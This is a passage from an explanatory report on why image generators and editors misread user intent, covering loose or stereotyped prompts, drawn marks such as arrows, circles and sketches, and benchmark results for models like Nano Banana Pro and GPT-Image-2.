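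In those scenes, requests for the stereotype succeeded 72.0% of the time and requests for the opposite 48.1%. In scenes where all three pictures from the open prompt showed the stereotype, those success rates were 97% and 54%, and 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite showed the stereotype. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man in every sample.

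Of the four models, Dai and colleagues tested only Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 on explicit requests. On prompts that left details unspecified, GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 had stereotype scores of 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5, similar to the scores of the other two. GPT Image 2 had the highest score, even though 99.6% of its pictures matched what the prompt specified. Better prompt-following does not remove defaults, because a picture of a white couple satisfies a wedding prompt that never mentions race.

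### What people ask for in practice

Researchers invented most of the prompts described so far. In *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks*, Taesiri, Bolton and colleagues (2025) instead studied a Reddit community where people post pictures and ask others to edit them. They collected 82,976 requests and 305,806 human edits, dating from 2013 to early 2025.

Of the requested actions, 32.9% were to delete something, 16.9% to adjust the overall look of the picture, 12.3% to add something and only 2.8% to move an object. More than half of the requests were about people, for example removing a stranger from the background or clearing up someone's skin.

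A language model sorted the requests by how much the acceptable results could vary, which is a reasonable measure of how underspecified they are. About 55.5% allowed little variation, such as requests to remove red-eye. Another 28.2% allowed some, and 16.3% allowed very different pictures, such as requests to make an image "look magical".

Even narrow requests can be ambiguous. In a sample request from Taesiri and colleagues, the user wants to remove "the 3rd girl from the left in light blue". This could mean the third girl in the row, who is wearing light blue, or the third of several girls in light blue. Another user wants a friend moved "closer to me". An editor with only the photograph has to work out which person is "me" and decide how close to move the friend.

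Taesiri and colleagues also had 49 AI editors, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and SeedEdit, carry out 328 of the requests. Each rater saw an AI edit and a human edit of the same picture, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better met the request. In 4,359 votes, raters preferred the human edit 66.0% of the time and the AI edit 25.8%. After weighting the results by how common each kind of edit was, the researchers estimated that AI could handle 33.35% of everyday requests.

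That estimate counts a request as handled when the AI edit beat or tied a skilled person's work, but an edit could lose that comparison and still satisfy the user. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and many of the 49 were weaker than the three best-known ones, so the figure is a poor guide to what current editors can do.

The AI editors did worse the less room a request left for interpretation. They won 30.7% of votes on the most open requests but 21.1% on the narrowest. Many different pictures can satisfy a request for something magical, but a request to remove one person has one right result, and any other change is a mistake.

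Misunderstanding the request was the most common reason an AI edit lost, accounting for 43% of the losses the researchers analysed. Some of these may really have been execution errors.

The AI editors also made changes nobody had requested. When the instruction was only to remove a background, SeedEdit and GPT-4o also improved the dog's face. The AI edits averaged 5.56 on an automatic measure of visual appeal, compared with 5.32 for the original pictures and 5.18 for the human edits. This is another form of default filling-in, and users have more reason to object to it. A user who doesn't mention the dog's face when requesting a new picture leaves it up to the model, but one requesting an edit almost certainly wants the face left alone.

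### What newer models have improved

Current models are much better at turning a loose request into a sensible edit. Ventura and colleagues tested this with 470 instructions such as "The heating just broke", for which an editor might add frost to the windows and a blanket to the sofa. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 9.5 out of 10, and the best open model, Qwen-Image-Edit, scored 7.5. Closed models tended to change too much of the original picture, while open models tended to change too little. Extra reasoning before drawing raised the open model Bagel's score from 4.5 to 5.8, but it sometimes made results worse when the instruction was already explicit.

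A high score here means the edit was a reasonable response to the instruction, but not necessarily the one a particular user had in mind, because the scoring accepts any change the instruction justifies. When the researchers ran the same loose instruction ten times, the results varied more than those from explicit instructions, especially with Gemini 3.1. A user with a definite picture in mind could therefore receive several reasonable edits and reject most of them.

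It is harder to tell whether models have become better at resolving genuinely ambiguous instructions, partly because test designers avoid them. *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) uses explicit instructions because an ambiguous one has no single correct answer to score against. *REALEDIT* (2025), which also draws on Reddit requests, removed ambiguous examples from its test set of more than 9,300. Progress on benchmarks like these is therefore little evidence that a model can work out which lamp a user means when a photograph contains two.

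Judging by the existing tests, loose requests now cause far fewer outright failures than they did in 2025, and models are much better at following layouts described from the viewer's position. They still fail more than half the time when directions are given from an object's own position. Negation and stereotyped defaults remain serious problems, although the negation tests used closed models from OpenAI and Google that are no longer their latest.

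### Shape, position and texture

Some intents are hard to write down even for a careful user. "A chair with a curved back" does not specify where the curve begins or how deep it is, and a description precise enough to settle both would read like a list of measurements. To describe a position, the user normally needs a nearby object, a direction and a distance, as in "slightly to the left of the lamp". The model can pick the wrong lamp, take "left" from the wrong point of view, or misjudge how far "slightly" is. "Shift the logo 20 pixels up", one of the sample requests in Taesiri and colleagues' appendix, avoids the problem, but only someone who has measured the picture can write it. This helps explain why designers prefer marks for spatial edits.

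Texture is hard to describe for a different reason, which is that many textures have no everyday name. A woollen blanket might have thick ribs or a fine, flat weave, and few people know the terms for either. *WiseEdit* (2025), an image-editing benchmark, includes tasks with several input pictures partly so that one picture can show the texture to apply to another.

People writing in a second language have fewer words to choose from. Someone who knows "rough" but not "frayed", "pitted" or "grainy" has to use the general word, which fits more pictures. Writing in one's own language is not always safer, because some systems translate the prompt into English first. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* gives the example of the Russian word "свидание", which means only a social meeting. In English it becomes "date", and the model may draw the fruit or a page from a calendar. Rereading the Russian prompt would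 not reveal the mistake.

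## Why arrows, circles and sketches are misread

An arrow can show a distance that would take a long sentence to describe, but it doesn't always show what should happen over that distance. Users draw marks to point at things, to give commands and to depict things they want in the picture, so a system has to identify a mark's purpose before it can follow the mark.

Suppose a user draws a red circle on the bare wall above the desk. The circle could mark the area that a typed request is about, form part of a command with the handwritten words "add a clock" beside it, or be a rough drawing of a round mirror. A mark that depicts the shape, size or place of something the user wants is a *scribble*, while a mark that points, labels or commands is an *annotation*. Many researchers use "scribble" for both.

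People rarely confuse marks that set off an area with marks that depict an object in printed diagrams. *The Cognitive Design of Tools of Thought* (Tversky, 2014) describes a page from Diderot's *Encyclopédie* with a busy pin factory at the top, rows of tools underneath and a frame around each part. Few readers would take the frames for objects in the factory. On a photograph of a desk, though, a drawn rectangle could mark off an area or depict a picture frame.

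*How Well Do Models Follow Visual Instructions?* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts marks by what the model has to work out for itself. A "selector" shows where to make a change, and a "blueprint" shows the form of the result, such as the outline of a dress. A "catalyst" shows a cause, such as the direction of the wind, and the model has to work out how hair and curtains would move.

### What people read into an arrow

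In *Lines, blobs, crosses and arrows*, the psychologists Tversky, Zacks and colleagues found that people's diagrams use a small set of simple figures, such as arrows, whose forms suggest meanings, and that readers rely on context to interpret them.

In *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams*, Heiser and Tversky (2006) showed 67 students a diagram of a car brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system, with or without arrows, and asked for a written description. With arrows, the average description contained 2.24 statements about how the machine worked and 0.52 about how its parts were arranged, compared with 1.26 and 1.65 without arrows. In a second experiment, 196 students read a description of one of the machines and then drew the machine. Of those who had read about how it worked, 67% added arrows, compared with 16% of those who had read about its layout.

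An arrow strongly suggests that something happens, but it doesn't specify what. Heiser and Tversky list pointing, connecting, sequence, change over time, paths and forces among its meanings. The students in their study also had the context of a diagram, which an image editor lacks. In a diagram of a bicycle pump, an arrow beside the handle almost certainly shows which way the handle moves. In a photograph that a user wants to change, the same arrow could just as well be a request for a longer handle.

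### The possible meanings of an arrow

| What the user may want | What helps to settle it |
|---|---|
| Identify an object or place | The tip touches it, and the words describe the whole change |
| Move an object | The arrow runs from a movable object to a free space |
| Turn an object | The arrow curves, or the object has an obvious front |
| Open or bend a part | The arrow starts on a jaw, lid or limb |
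| Stretch a part | The arrow starts at a tip or an edge |
| Enlarge or shrink an object | Several arrows point away from its centre or towards it |
| Copy a colour or pattern | The arrow joins two objects, and the words name the attribute |
| Set the direction of light or wind | The words mention light or wind |

An arrow's shape is a weak clue to its meaning. A straight arrow can mean "turn", and *SketchDynamics* (2026), a study of sketches for animation, reports arrows that could indicate either movement or rotation. In *Code Shaping* (2025), programmers edited code by drawing on it, and they used arrows to give a command, to supply information the command needed and to show where the change should go.

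Even an arrow with a clear start and end can leave it unclear what should move. *Inpaint4Drag* (2025) gives an example from drag-based editing, in which the user marks a start point and an end point. One drag on a picture of a polar bear could mean move the bear, bend its forearm, raise its hand, stretch its upper body or shift the whole scene. The system resolves the ambiguity by having the user brush over the region that should change shape, which adds a step.

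*Drag as Evidence* (2026) uses the structure of the object to interpret a drag. Its guidelines favour a realistic, coherent edit over moving one tiny feature. A drag that starts on a jaw probably means "open" or "close", and one that starts on the tip of a leaf probably changes the leaf's length or shape. A drag on a nose may be meant to turn the whole head. These are sensible defaults for most photographs, but a user who wants to lengthen the nose could get a turned head instead.

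Neither approach would help much with the upward arrow beside the left lamp, because the arrow doesn't start on any part of the lamp. The arrow could also mean "towards the back of the desk", a reading missing from the earlier list of edits, because objects further back on a flat surface appear higher in a photograph. Moving the lamp back would make it look smaller, so the typed word "bigger" makes this reading unlikely, but it would be a serious possibility without the typed words.

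A typed instruction can explain what an arrow is for but leave unclear which direction it indicates. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the instruction is to relight the scene with the main light "coming from the red arrow direction". If the arrow points right, the light could be travelling to the right from the left, or it could be coming from the right. For wind, they ask for an effect "aligned with" the arrow, which is clearer.

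### Circles and crosses

A circle's meaning depends largely on what is inside it. A circle around a chair probably selects the chair, while one around an empty patch of floor probably shows where to add something. Zhao and colleagues use circles in both ways and add a written note to specify the change. But whether an area counts as empty is a matter of judgement. A circle on the seat of a sofa could select a cushion, select the whole sofa or show where to put a cat.

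The extent of a circle can also be misread, because people seldom trace an object exactly. Zhao and colleagues prepared their editor for this by training it on loose circles, with a gap between the object and the line of 0.25 to 0.45 times the object's approximate radius. For a round object, background then fills 36 to 52% of the circle. An editor trained this way should learn to find the object inside the circle rather than treat the line as a boundary. That works for "make this blue" but not for "blur everything in here", where the user means the boundary literally. A loose circle also leaves it unclear whether a user has selected a lampshade or the entire lamp.

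A cross commonly means either "remove this" or "move it here". *ScribbleEdit* (Ren, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses both meanings in a test of editing with marks alone. A cross through a circled object means "remove this", while a cross near a boxed object means "move it here". If a hurried user draws the second kind of cross so that it clips the edge of the box, the two instructions differ almost only in the shape of the outline.

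What lies under a cross often helps show what the cross means. A cross on bare desk can't mean "remove this object", so it probably marks a destination or a place to add something. A cross on a small object is harder to interpret, since people also use crosses to choose options on paper forms. Writing "remove it" beside the cross rules out other meanings, and Zhao and colleagues found that models trained with this note removed objects much more successfully.

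### Handwritten notes

A handwritten note has all the ambiguities of typed text and some of its own. If a user writes "OPEN" beside a shop door, the system could open the door, add an "OPEN" sign or treat the note as a label for a shop that is already open. The word "sofa" beside an armchair might be a mistaken label or a request to replace the armchair with a sofa.

Zhao and colleagues avoid most of this by starting every note with "add", "remove", "change" or "replace". People who haven't been told how to word their notes may be less consistent. Putting quotation marks around words that should appear in the picture would also help, but only if the model reads quoted words as text to include.

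The system also has to read the handwriting. If it can't make out a word, it may fall back on the other marks. Mistaking one word for another is worse, as when a badly written "lamp" is read as "lamb" and an animal appears on the desk. The desk in the picture makes this error somewhat less likely, because people ask for lamps on desks far more often than lambs. However, a user who did want a lamb would be more likely to get a lamp.

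Training on a variety of fonts seems to help models follow handwritten instructions. Zhao and colleagues trained one model on a single font and another on several, including handwriting styles, then asked participants to handwrite instructions. Across 200 comparisons of the resulting pictures, the model trained on several fonts scored 1,617 on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, and the other scored 1,383. Under the standard Elo formula, people would prefer the first model's picture about 79% of the time. These scores measure preference, not how often either model misread a word.

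### Several marks at once

If a picture has three circles and three notes, the model must work out which note goes with which circle, even when every mark is clear on its own. A note halfway between two circles could belong to either, and overlapping circles could mark two objects or only the area they share.

*Rethinking Scribble-Guided Image Editing* (2026) identifies two main failures when a picture contains several marks with matching typed instructions. The model makes an edit in the wrong marked area, or it leaves an edit out. To test whether the model was just not used to seeing extra marks, the researchers trained one on pictures with additional, meaningless marks. This made no reliable difference. Training on complete examples, with several marks, several instructions and all the resulting edits, helped substantially. The difficulty seems to lie more in matching each instruction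 to its mark than in handling a crowded picture.

Those complete examples used a different colour for each mark so that the words could refer to "the blue circle". However, colour can also cause confusion. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, a red circle marks the start of a move and a green circle marks the end, but a user might choose green only because red is hard to see against a brick wall.

*Code Shaping* groups related marks each time the user lifts the pen. This can help with an arrow drawn in three strokes, but the system still has to identify which strokes belong together.

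### How literally to follow a sketch

A system that interprets a mark as a drawing of something must also determine how closely to follow it. A stick figure with a huge head is usually a poor drawing of an ordinary person, but sometimes it is an accurate drawing of a big-headed cartoon character.

The same drawing can deserve different readings depending on who made it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of people who sketch a person want an oversized head, and that 90% of those people draw one. Everyone else draws one by accident with probability e. The chance that an oversized head is deliberate is then:

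P(deliberate | oversized head) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × e)

If beginners draw the head wrong by accident 30% of the time (e = 0.3), the chance that an odd-looking head is deliberate is about 14%. If trained illustrators do so 2% of the time (e = 0.02), the chance is about 70%. A system that always corrects the head will suit most beginners and annoy most illustrators. The system may not know who is drawing, but it can use the rest of the sketch as evidence, since someone who gets the hands and perspective right probably meant to draw the head that way.

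Lin, Xia and Ye (2025) interviewed eight users of image generators for *SketchFlex* and found a similar divide. Professional painters preferred line sketches and blocks of colour, while people with little painting experience wanted to draw rough shapes and have the system recognise them. One of the less experienced users hoped for a tool where "If I just draw a stick man, it knows it is a person", and where a few lines would become an ocean and a circle would become the sun.

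Following rough shapes too closely gives poor results, especially with several objects. Lin and colleagues show pictures from earlier methods in which a man isn't holding his umbrella and a railway-style carriage contains water. Their own system uses the user's drawing as a loose guide. It generates each object separately to find a more realistic shape, then traces the new outlines and combines them. The user can adjust these outlines before the image model follows them closely. In a study with 12 participants, the results matched users' intentions better than those of a method that worked directly from rough regions. The system is for novices, though, and its corrections could remove proportions that a caricaturist wanted.

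A user may also want the system to follow some features of a sketch and ignore others. Position is often deliberate even when the shape is crude. Size is less certain, because people enlarge things to make them visible, as Tversky notes mapmakers do with roads. Colour may be deliberate, or it may just be the colour of the pen. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user sketches a ballet dress in red ink over a woman and types a request for the dress "shown in the red sketch annotations". Their alternative typed description asks for a "vibrant red" dress, but nothing in the original instruction shows that the user wanted the dress itself to be red.

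Some sketches are vague on purpose. An architect may draw two loose, touching shapes to record that the kitchen should be next to the dining room, without deciding where the walls go. Straightening the lines would add a decision the architect hasn't made. *Ambiguous intentions* (Gross and Do, 1996) describes a pen-based, paper-like interface for creative design that aimed to preserve the ambiguity and imprecision of a freehand drawing instead of turning every line into a definite shape at once.

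An image model can't do quite the same, because it has to put the wall somewhere in a finished picture. It could offer several pictures with different walls, or keep the rendering as rough as the sketch. A single polished picture is more likely to make the designer think the wall's position is settled.

### Can people tell what a sketch shows?

People and software both misread some sketches. Demić and Čehovin Zajc (2025), in *Back To The Drawing Board*, built a system that searches for the photograph a sketch depicts. They used 10,000 photographs, each sketched by one of 100 people who were not expert artists. In a test on 3,000 sketches by people whose drawings it had not trained on, the system ranked the right photograph first for 60.0% and among the top ten for 86.1%.

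To find out how much of the difficulty lay in the drawings, the researchers showed people some of the sketches with the photographs the system had suggested, and asked them in an online form which photograph suited each sketch best. For some sketches, most participants preferred the system's first choice to the photograph the sketch was made from. Other sketches were too vague for participants to identify the right photograph reliably. For the rest, people almost always found the right photograph, but the system had ranked it too low.

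The paper doesn't report how many people took part or what share of the sketches fell into each group. The researchers also selected the sketches, so the survey can't provide a human error rate to compare with a model's. It does show that some misreadings come from the drawing. If most people think a sketch looks more like a different photograph, a system that picks that photograph has made a reasonable choice, even though it got the intent wrong. Sketches that people read correctly but the system didn't are better evidence of a fault in the system.

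Choosing from a set of photographs is easier than generating a picture, because the set excludes most wrong answers. When Demić and Čehovin Zajc added up to 40,000 more photographs to the search, some of the new ones replaced the right answer as the top result. But participants had only the sketch, while image model users can usually add a few words.

### Conventions for marking tools

Designers of marking tools can reduce the guesswork by fixing the meaning of each mark in advance, as Ren et al. and Zhao et al. did for research systems. Reve, a commercial image service, instead offers separate tools for pointing and drawing.

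| Edit | Ren and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Reve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Circle the object and put a cross through it | Circle the object, scrawl over it and write "remove it" | Select the object and ask for its removal |
| Move | Box the object and put a cross at the destination | Draw an arrow from a red circle to a green one | Select the object and move it |
| Resize | Circle the object and add arrows pointing in or out | Not included | Select the object and resize it |
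| Flip | Draw two horizontal arrows pointing in opposite directions | Not included | No special mark |
| Add | Not included | Circle an area and write "add" and the object's name | Highlight an area or draw a rough shape, then describe the object |

The two research schemes use arrows differently. Ren and colleagues use them for resizing and flipping but never for moving, while Zhao and colleagues use them only for moving. Someone who had learned one scheme would make mistakes with the other.

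Reve has separate tools for pointing to an area or object ("Spotlight" and "Select") and for depicting something new ("Draw"). The user has to choose the right tool, but the model is unlikely to mistake a circle made with "Draw" for a selection. It is less clear how literally the model should take the drawing, because Reve describes "Draw" both as a way to sketch "a rough shape", such as an oval that becomes a boulder, and as a way to illustrate an object's "specific visual appearance".

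*Code Shaping* took a similar approach to commands by giving each brush a fixed meaning, so a drawing made with the "replace" brush could only be a replacement for existing code.

A general-purpose model may not follow a convention just because it has been published. Ren and colleagues described their convention in prompts to Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, but the results were little better than when the prompt only named the possible edits.

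## How well current models follow drawn instructions

The best current models usually follow a mark that shows where to make a change, as long as a typed instruction describes the change. They do much worse when the mark has to convey a direction, a physical cause or the whole request. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, where researchers supplied the marks and knew in advance what the right edit was.

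### Marks with a typed request

VIBE, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, covers the widest range of marks. It has 1,034 cases across ten tasks, and the researchers used it to test seven commercial editors and ten open ones. Every case pairs a typed instruction with a visual one. For example, a red box on a street scene comes with a typed request to add another yellow cab inside the box.

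The table shows scores out of 100 for Google's Nano Banana Pro, the best model overall, and for whichever open model did best on each task.

| What the mark does | Task | Nano Banana Pro | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects an object or place | Remove an object | 94.1 | 26.2 |
| | Replace an object | 88.3 | 54.4 |
| | Add an object | 82.2 | 64.6 |
| | Move an object | 74.8 | 14.5 |
| Gives the form of the result | Turn a sketch into a finished object | 88.0 | 71.5 |
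| | Copy a pose from a second picture | 72.3 | 28.8 |
| | Turn an object to face a drawn direction | 36.0 | 28.1 |
| Stands for a physical cause | Relight the scene | 60.3 | 33.7 |
| | Apply wind | 59.3 | 44.4 |
| | Draw the path of a billiard ball | 15.9 | 6.0 |

Nano Banana Pro averaged 84.8 on marks that select, 65.5 on marks that give a form and 45.2 on marks that stand for a cause. Scores differed widely between tasks in the same group. The model was better at turning a sketch into a finished object than at moving an object, although sketches belong to the form group, which is supposedly harder. Without the task of rotating objects, the form group's average would be 80.2.

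In one of the turning tasks, the user draws a green pyramid and asks for a baby and its chair to face the way the pyramid points. The model has to work out which way the baby faces now, interpret a flat drawing of a pyramid as a direction in three dimensions, and draw parts of the baby that the photograph doesn't show. A failure at any of these steps lowers the score, so the score of 36.0 doesn't measure how often the model misread the pyramid.

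The billiards score is even weaker evidence of how well models read drawn instructions. The arrow clearly shows which way the white ball starts moving, but the model also has to calculate two to seven collisions, and even a person who understood the arrow could get the path wrong.

Moving an object is a more ordinary request, but most models did poorly at it. The other six commercial models scored 33 to 49 on moves and 69 to 97 on removals. To move an object, a model must identify two places, fill the gap at one and redraw the object at the other.

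### How VIBE scores an edit

GPT-5.1 judges each result after receiving the original picture, the typed instruction, the marks and the edited picture. For marks that select, it gives three ratings between 0 and 1:

- *Instruction adherence* is the share of three checks that the edit passes: the right place, the right kind of operation, and agreement with the typed words.
- *Contextual preservation* is 1 if the rest of the picture stayed the same and 0 if it didn't.
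- *Visual coherence* is the share of three checks on style, blending and the absence of visible flaws.

The score is the geometric mean of the three:

score = (adherence × preservation × coherence)^(1/3)

Suppose a user circles a vase and asks the model to remove it. The model does so and leaves everything else alone, but a smear remains on the table. Adherence and preservation are both 1 and coherence is 2/3, so the score is their geometric mean, (1 × 1 × 2/3)^(1/3) = 0.874, or 87.4 out of 100. If the model also changed the colour of the wall, preservation would be 0 and the score would be 0, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 55.6.

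A stray change can therefore lower the score more than a misreading. If the model replaced the vase with a different one, it could pass the location check but fail the other two adherence checks. With full marks for preservation and coherence, the edit would still score 69.3. So Nano Banana Pro's score of 94.1 on removal does not mean 94.1% of its removals were correct.

To test the judge, four experts scored 200 edits from Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1 using the same criteria. The correlation between the experts' average scores and the judge's was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This strongly supports using the judge to compare models. However, the edits ranged in difficulty from easy removals to billiards, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. A judge that was consistently too generous could also have a high correlation with the experts.

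### Several requests at once

Zhang and colleagues also combined marked requests on a single picture, such as removing one object, replacing another and moving a third. Nano Banana Pro's average score fell from 84.8 for one request to 80.2 for two and 75.5 for three. GPT-Image-1's fell from 58.6 for one request to 42.9 for three. The researchers kept the requests from overlapping, so the models did not have to work out which of two crossing circles a note belonged to.

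Small differences between models on the cases with three requests mean little, because there were only 60 such cases. When *Rethinking Scribble-Guided Image Editing* repeated the test three times on Wan 2.7 Pro, a newer commercial editor, the scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 points.

### Newer models

*Rethinking Scribble-Guided Image Editing*, from May 2026, gives VIBE scores for several newer models, though only on the tasks where marks select something. It also reports the results of training Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an open editor, on pictures with marks.

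| Model | Add | Remove | Replace | Move | Three requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 82.2 | 94.1 | 88.3 | 74.8 | 75.5 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 83.3 | 95.3 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 61.3 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 90.6 | 91.9 | 87.2 | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| Wan 2.7 Pro | 90.5 | 93.9 | 88.3 | 51.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 86.7 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 30.4 | 59.1 |
| The same editor, trained on marks | 90.7 | 94.8 | 86.5 | 84.9 | 76.7 |

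The commercial models in the table are all good at removal and replacement, and most of the recent progress is in moving objects. Seedream improved by more than 33 points on that task from one version to the next. The trained open editor had the highest average for single requests, 89.2, so the large gap between commercial and open models in February seems to have been mainly due to training.

Training on one kind of mark doesn't reliably help with another. Training the editor only on removals raised its removal score to 97.2 but lowered its score for moves from 30.4 to 17.0. The kind of picture used in training mattered less. On real photographs, an editor trained on artificial composites scored 85.6 for instruction adherence, and one trained on real photographs scored 86.3. Apparently, the untrained editor needed examples of what marks mean more than it needed realistic pictures.

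Neither set of VIBE results includes an OpenAI model newer than GPT-Image-1. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Image-2.6, which it promoted partly for more precise editing, so GPT-Image-1's scores are a poor guide to what the company's tools can do now.

The ranking of models can also change with the kind of visual instruction. *VIF-Bench* (2026) covers visual instructions for pictures generated from several reference images. GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-1.5 both scored above Nano Banana Pro on it, although GPT-Image-1 scored far below Nano Banana Pro on VIBE. Two judges, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced the same ranking, so a judge's bias toward its own company's models probably doesn't explain the difference.

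### Marks without a typed request

In VIBE, the typed words name the operation, such as "remove" or "replace", and the mark only has to show where to apply it. Ren and colleagues tested models on marks that have to convey both. Their benchmark, ScribbleEdit, has 250 test pictures, 50 each for moving, removing, enlarging, shrinking and flipping an object. Every picture came with the same prompt, so only the marks showed which edit to make.

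A classifier compared the pictures before and after editing to identify which operation the model had performed. The best existing model, Nano Banana, performed the right one in 32.9% of cases, and the other six scored between 22% and 28%. A model that always performed the same operation would score 20%.

Some models did well on only one kind of edit. OmniGen2 got 96% of the shrinking cases right but no more than 10% of any other kind. Nano Banana got every removal right but only 4% of the moves, because the classifier labelled most of its edits as removals. Ren and colleagues think many of those edits were random changes. They had checked the classifier by hand and found it 96.9% accurate, but they used edits from their own trained editor, so its labels for Nano Banana's stranger results are less certain.

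Training made a large difference here too. After ordinary training on marked pictures, OmniGen2 scored 66.0%. Adding a signal that identified the type of mark raised the score to 93.6%. Separate versions that were each trained on only one operation, and so didn't have to tell the marks apart, averaged 96.0%. OmniGen2 could therefore learn to carry out these edits, and much of the remaining difficulty was in recognising which edit the marks called for.

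The classifier's input doesn't include the marks, though. If a user marks the left lamp to be enlarged and the model enlarges the one on the right, the classifier can still count the edit as correct. The 93.6% is the share of edits with the correct operation, and the share with the correct result may be lower.

GPT-Image-1 took part in both of these tests and in a third by Zhao and colleagues, so its results give a rough idea of how much the words contribute:

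| Benchmark | Words that came with the marks | Removal | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBE | A typed request for each picture | 69.0 | 47.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | A short note on the picture for removals, none for moves | 52.8 | 16.3 |
| ScribbleEdit | The same explanation of the marks every time | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The three benchmarks use different pictures and scoring methods, so the exact gaps between their scores mean little. But scores fall for both kinds of edit as the typed request becomes less specific, which suggests that a model's success on VIBE depends heavily on that request.

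### Marks compared with a written description

Marks should be especially useful in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, because many of its 419 cases show several similar objects. The researchers tested six public editors in two ways. In one, the editor received the picture with marks and short notes drawn on it, and no typed prompt. In the other, it received the clean picture and a typed description that specified the object and the change.

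| Editor | Marks and notes on the picture | Typed description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 19.8 | 62.5 |
| FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 23.1 | 54.5 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 37.6 | 55.5 |
| Step1X-Edit-v1p2 | 37.9 | 49.8 |
| JoyAI-Image-Edit | 46.4 | 65.4 |
| VibeEdit, trained on marks | 79.9 | Not tested |

All six models scored higher with a text description than with drawn marks. Across the five kinds of edit, marks scored higher in only one of the 30 comparisons, when JoyAI added objects. The widest gap was in replacing objects, where FireRed scored 19.0 from marks and 78.9 from text.

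VibeEdit's score shows that marks can convey these edits well to a model trained to read them. Even before its final round of training, VibeEdit scored 67.8, about the same as FireRed with a 21-word description. After training on red strokes, its score dropped by no more than 0.6 points when the strokes were blue or yellow.

Some of VibeEdit's lead comes from the design of the test. It was trained with the same marking scheme the benchmark uses, while the other editors had to infer what the marks meant. The final round of training also rewarded the model for passing the same kinds of checks that make up the benchmark score, so part of the gain from that round may come from fitting the scoring method better.

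The comparison shows that marks were a poor substitute for a typed description in editors with little or no training on marks. No editor received both the marked picture and the description, so the results don't show whether adding marks to a description would have helped or done harm. An editor that understood the marks could also lose points for leaving them in the picture.

### Visual cues that don't match the picture

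Every mark in VIBE comes with a request that the model can carry out, so attempting the edit is always the right response. But real users sometimes upload the wrong picture or ask the model to remove something that isn't there.

*SpotEdit* (Ghazanfari, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar problem using reference pictures instead of drawn marks. One instruction is to replace the red ball in one picture with the toy car in another. In about 40% of its 500 cases, the relevant object is missing from either the picture to edit or the reference picture, and the correct response is to return the original unchanged.

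Models usually went ahead even when the object was missing. When it was missing from the picture to edit, GPT-4o failed in 81% of cases with artificial pictures and 92% with real ones. When it was missing from the reference, the figures were 76% and 72%. The open model BAGEL failed less often than GPT-4o in the first situation (62% and 56%) and about as often in the second.

Some of these edits are easier to defend than others. If the reference picture contains no toy car, a model that draws an ordinary one has still followed the written instruction, and some users would be happy with the result. If there is no red ball to replace, the model has to invent a place for the car. If a model could ask the user a question, that would be better than either inserting the car or silently returning the same picture, but the benchmark counts only the unchanged picture as correct.

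The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more careful. The results still suggest that benchmarks of drawn instructions should include cases where the marked area doesn't contain the object named in the text. For example, if a user circles an empty part of the desk and types "remove the lamp", the system could remove the nearest lamp. That would be right if the user had drawn carelessly, but wrong if they had opened the wrong photograph.

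### Exact edits and execution errors

Tests with very clear typed instructions help separate execution errors from misreadings, because they show how much can go wrong in producing the image alone. *PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses software to generate pictures of simple coloured shapes, each with an instruction that has exactly one correct result, such as moving a shape 50 pixels to the right. It tested 11 models on 1,920 of these problems, covering 20 operations.

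No judge model is involved. Software compares the result with the correct picture pixel by pixel:

score = correctly changed / (correctly changed + wrongly changed + wrongly altered elsewhere)

The first two quantities are counts of pixels that should have changed, and the third is a count of pixels that should have stayed the same. The software calculates the score at eleven levels of colour tolerance, from an exact match to a difference visible at a glance, and averages the results.

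Google's Nano Banana 2 had the highest average, 17.1%, and GPT-Image-2 scored 16.3%. GPT-Image-2 reached 50.6% on removing shapes but only 17.5% on moving them and 7.8% on resizing them. These scores are far lower than the VIBE scores, but the scoring is also far stricter. If a model perfectly makes an edit that should change 1% of the picture but also shifts the colour of another 5% beyond the tolerance, it scores 1 / (1 + 0 + 5), or about 17%, even though a user might not notice anything wrong.

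Stray changes of this kind were very common. Models typically altered one to eight times as many pixels as they should have for the largest edits, and about 50 to 1,400 times as many for the smallest. Other results had the right shape in the wrong colour or slightly out of place, and some showed no edit at all. An unchanged picture could come from a misreading, but a shape in the right colour that is slightly too far left almost certainly comes from poor execution.

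Replacing a plain background with stripes lowered Nano Banana 2's score from 21.9% to 10.8% and GPT-Image-2's from 20.9% to 12.1%. Stripes don't change what "move the triangle" means, so most of the drop is probably because the result is harder to draw.

PaintBench contains no drawn marks, and its flat shapes are unlike photographs. But Xu and colleagues found that the models' scores on it closely tracked their scores on a second set of problems about editing charts, so the weakness isn't limited to coloured shapes. The results suggest that a model could correctly read an arrow showing exactly how tall a lamp should be and still draw the lamp at the wrong height. GPT-Image-2 was poor at making a shape exactly the right size even when the instruction was clear and the shape was simple.

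### Following an instruction and matching an intent

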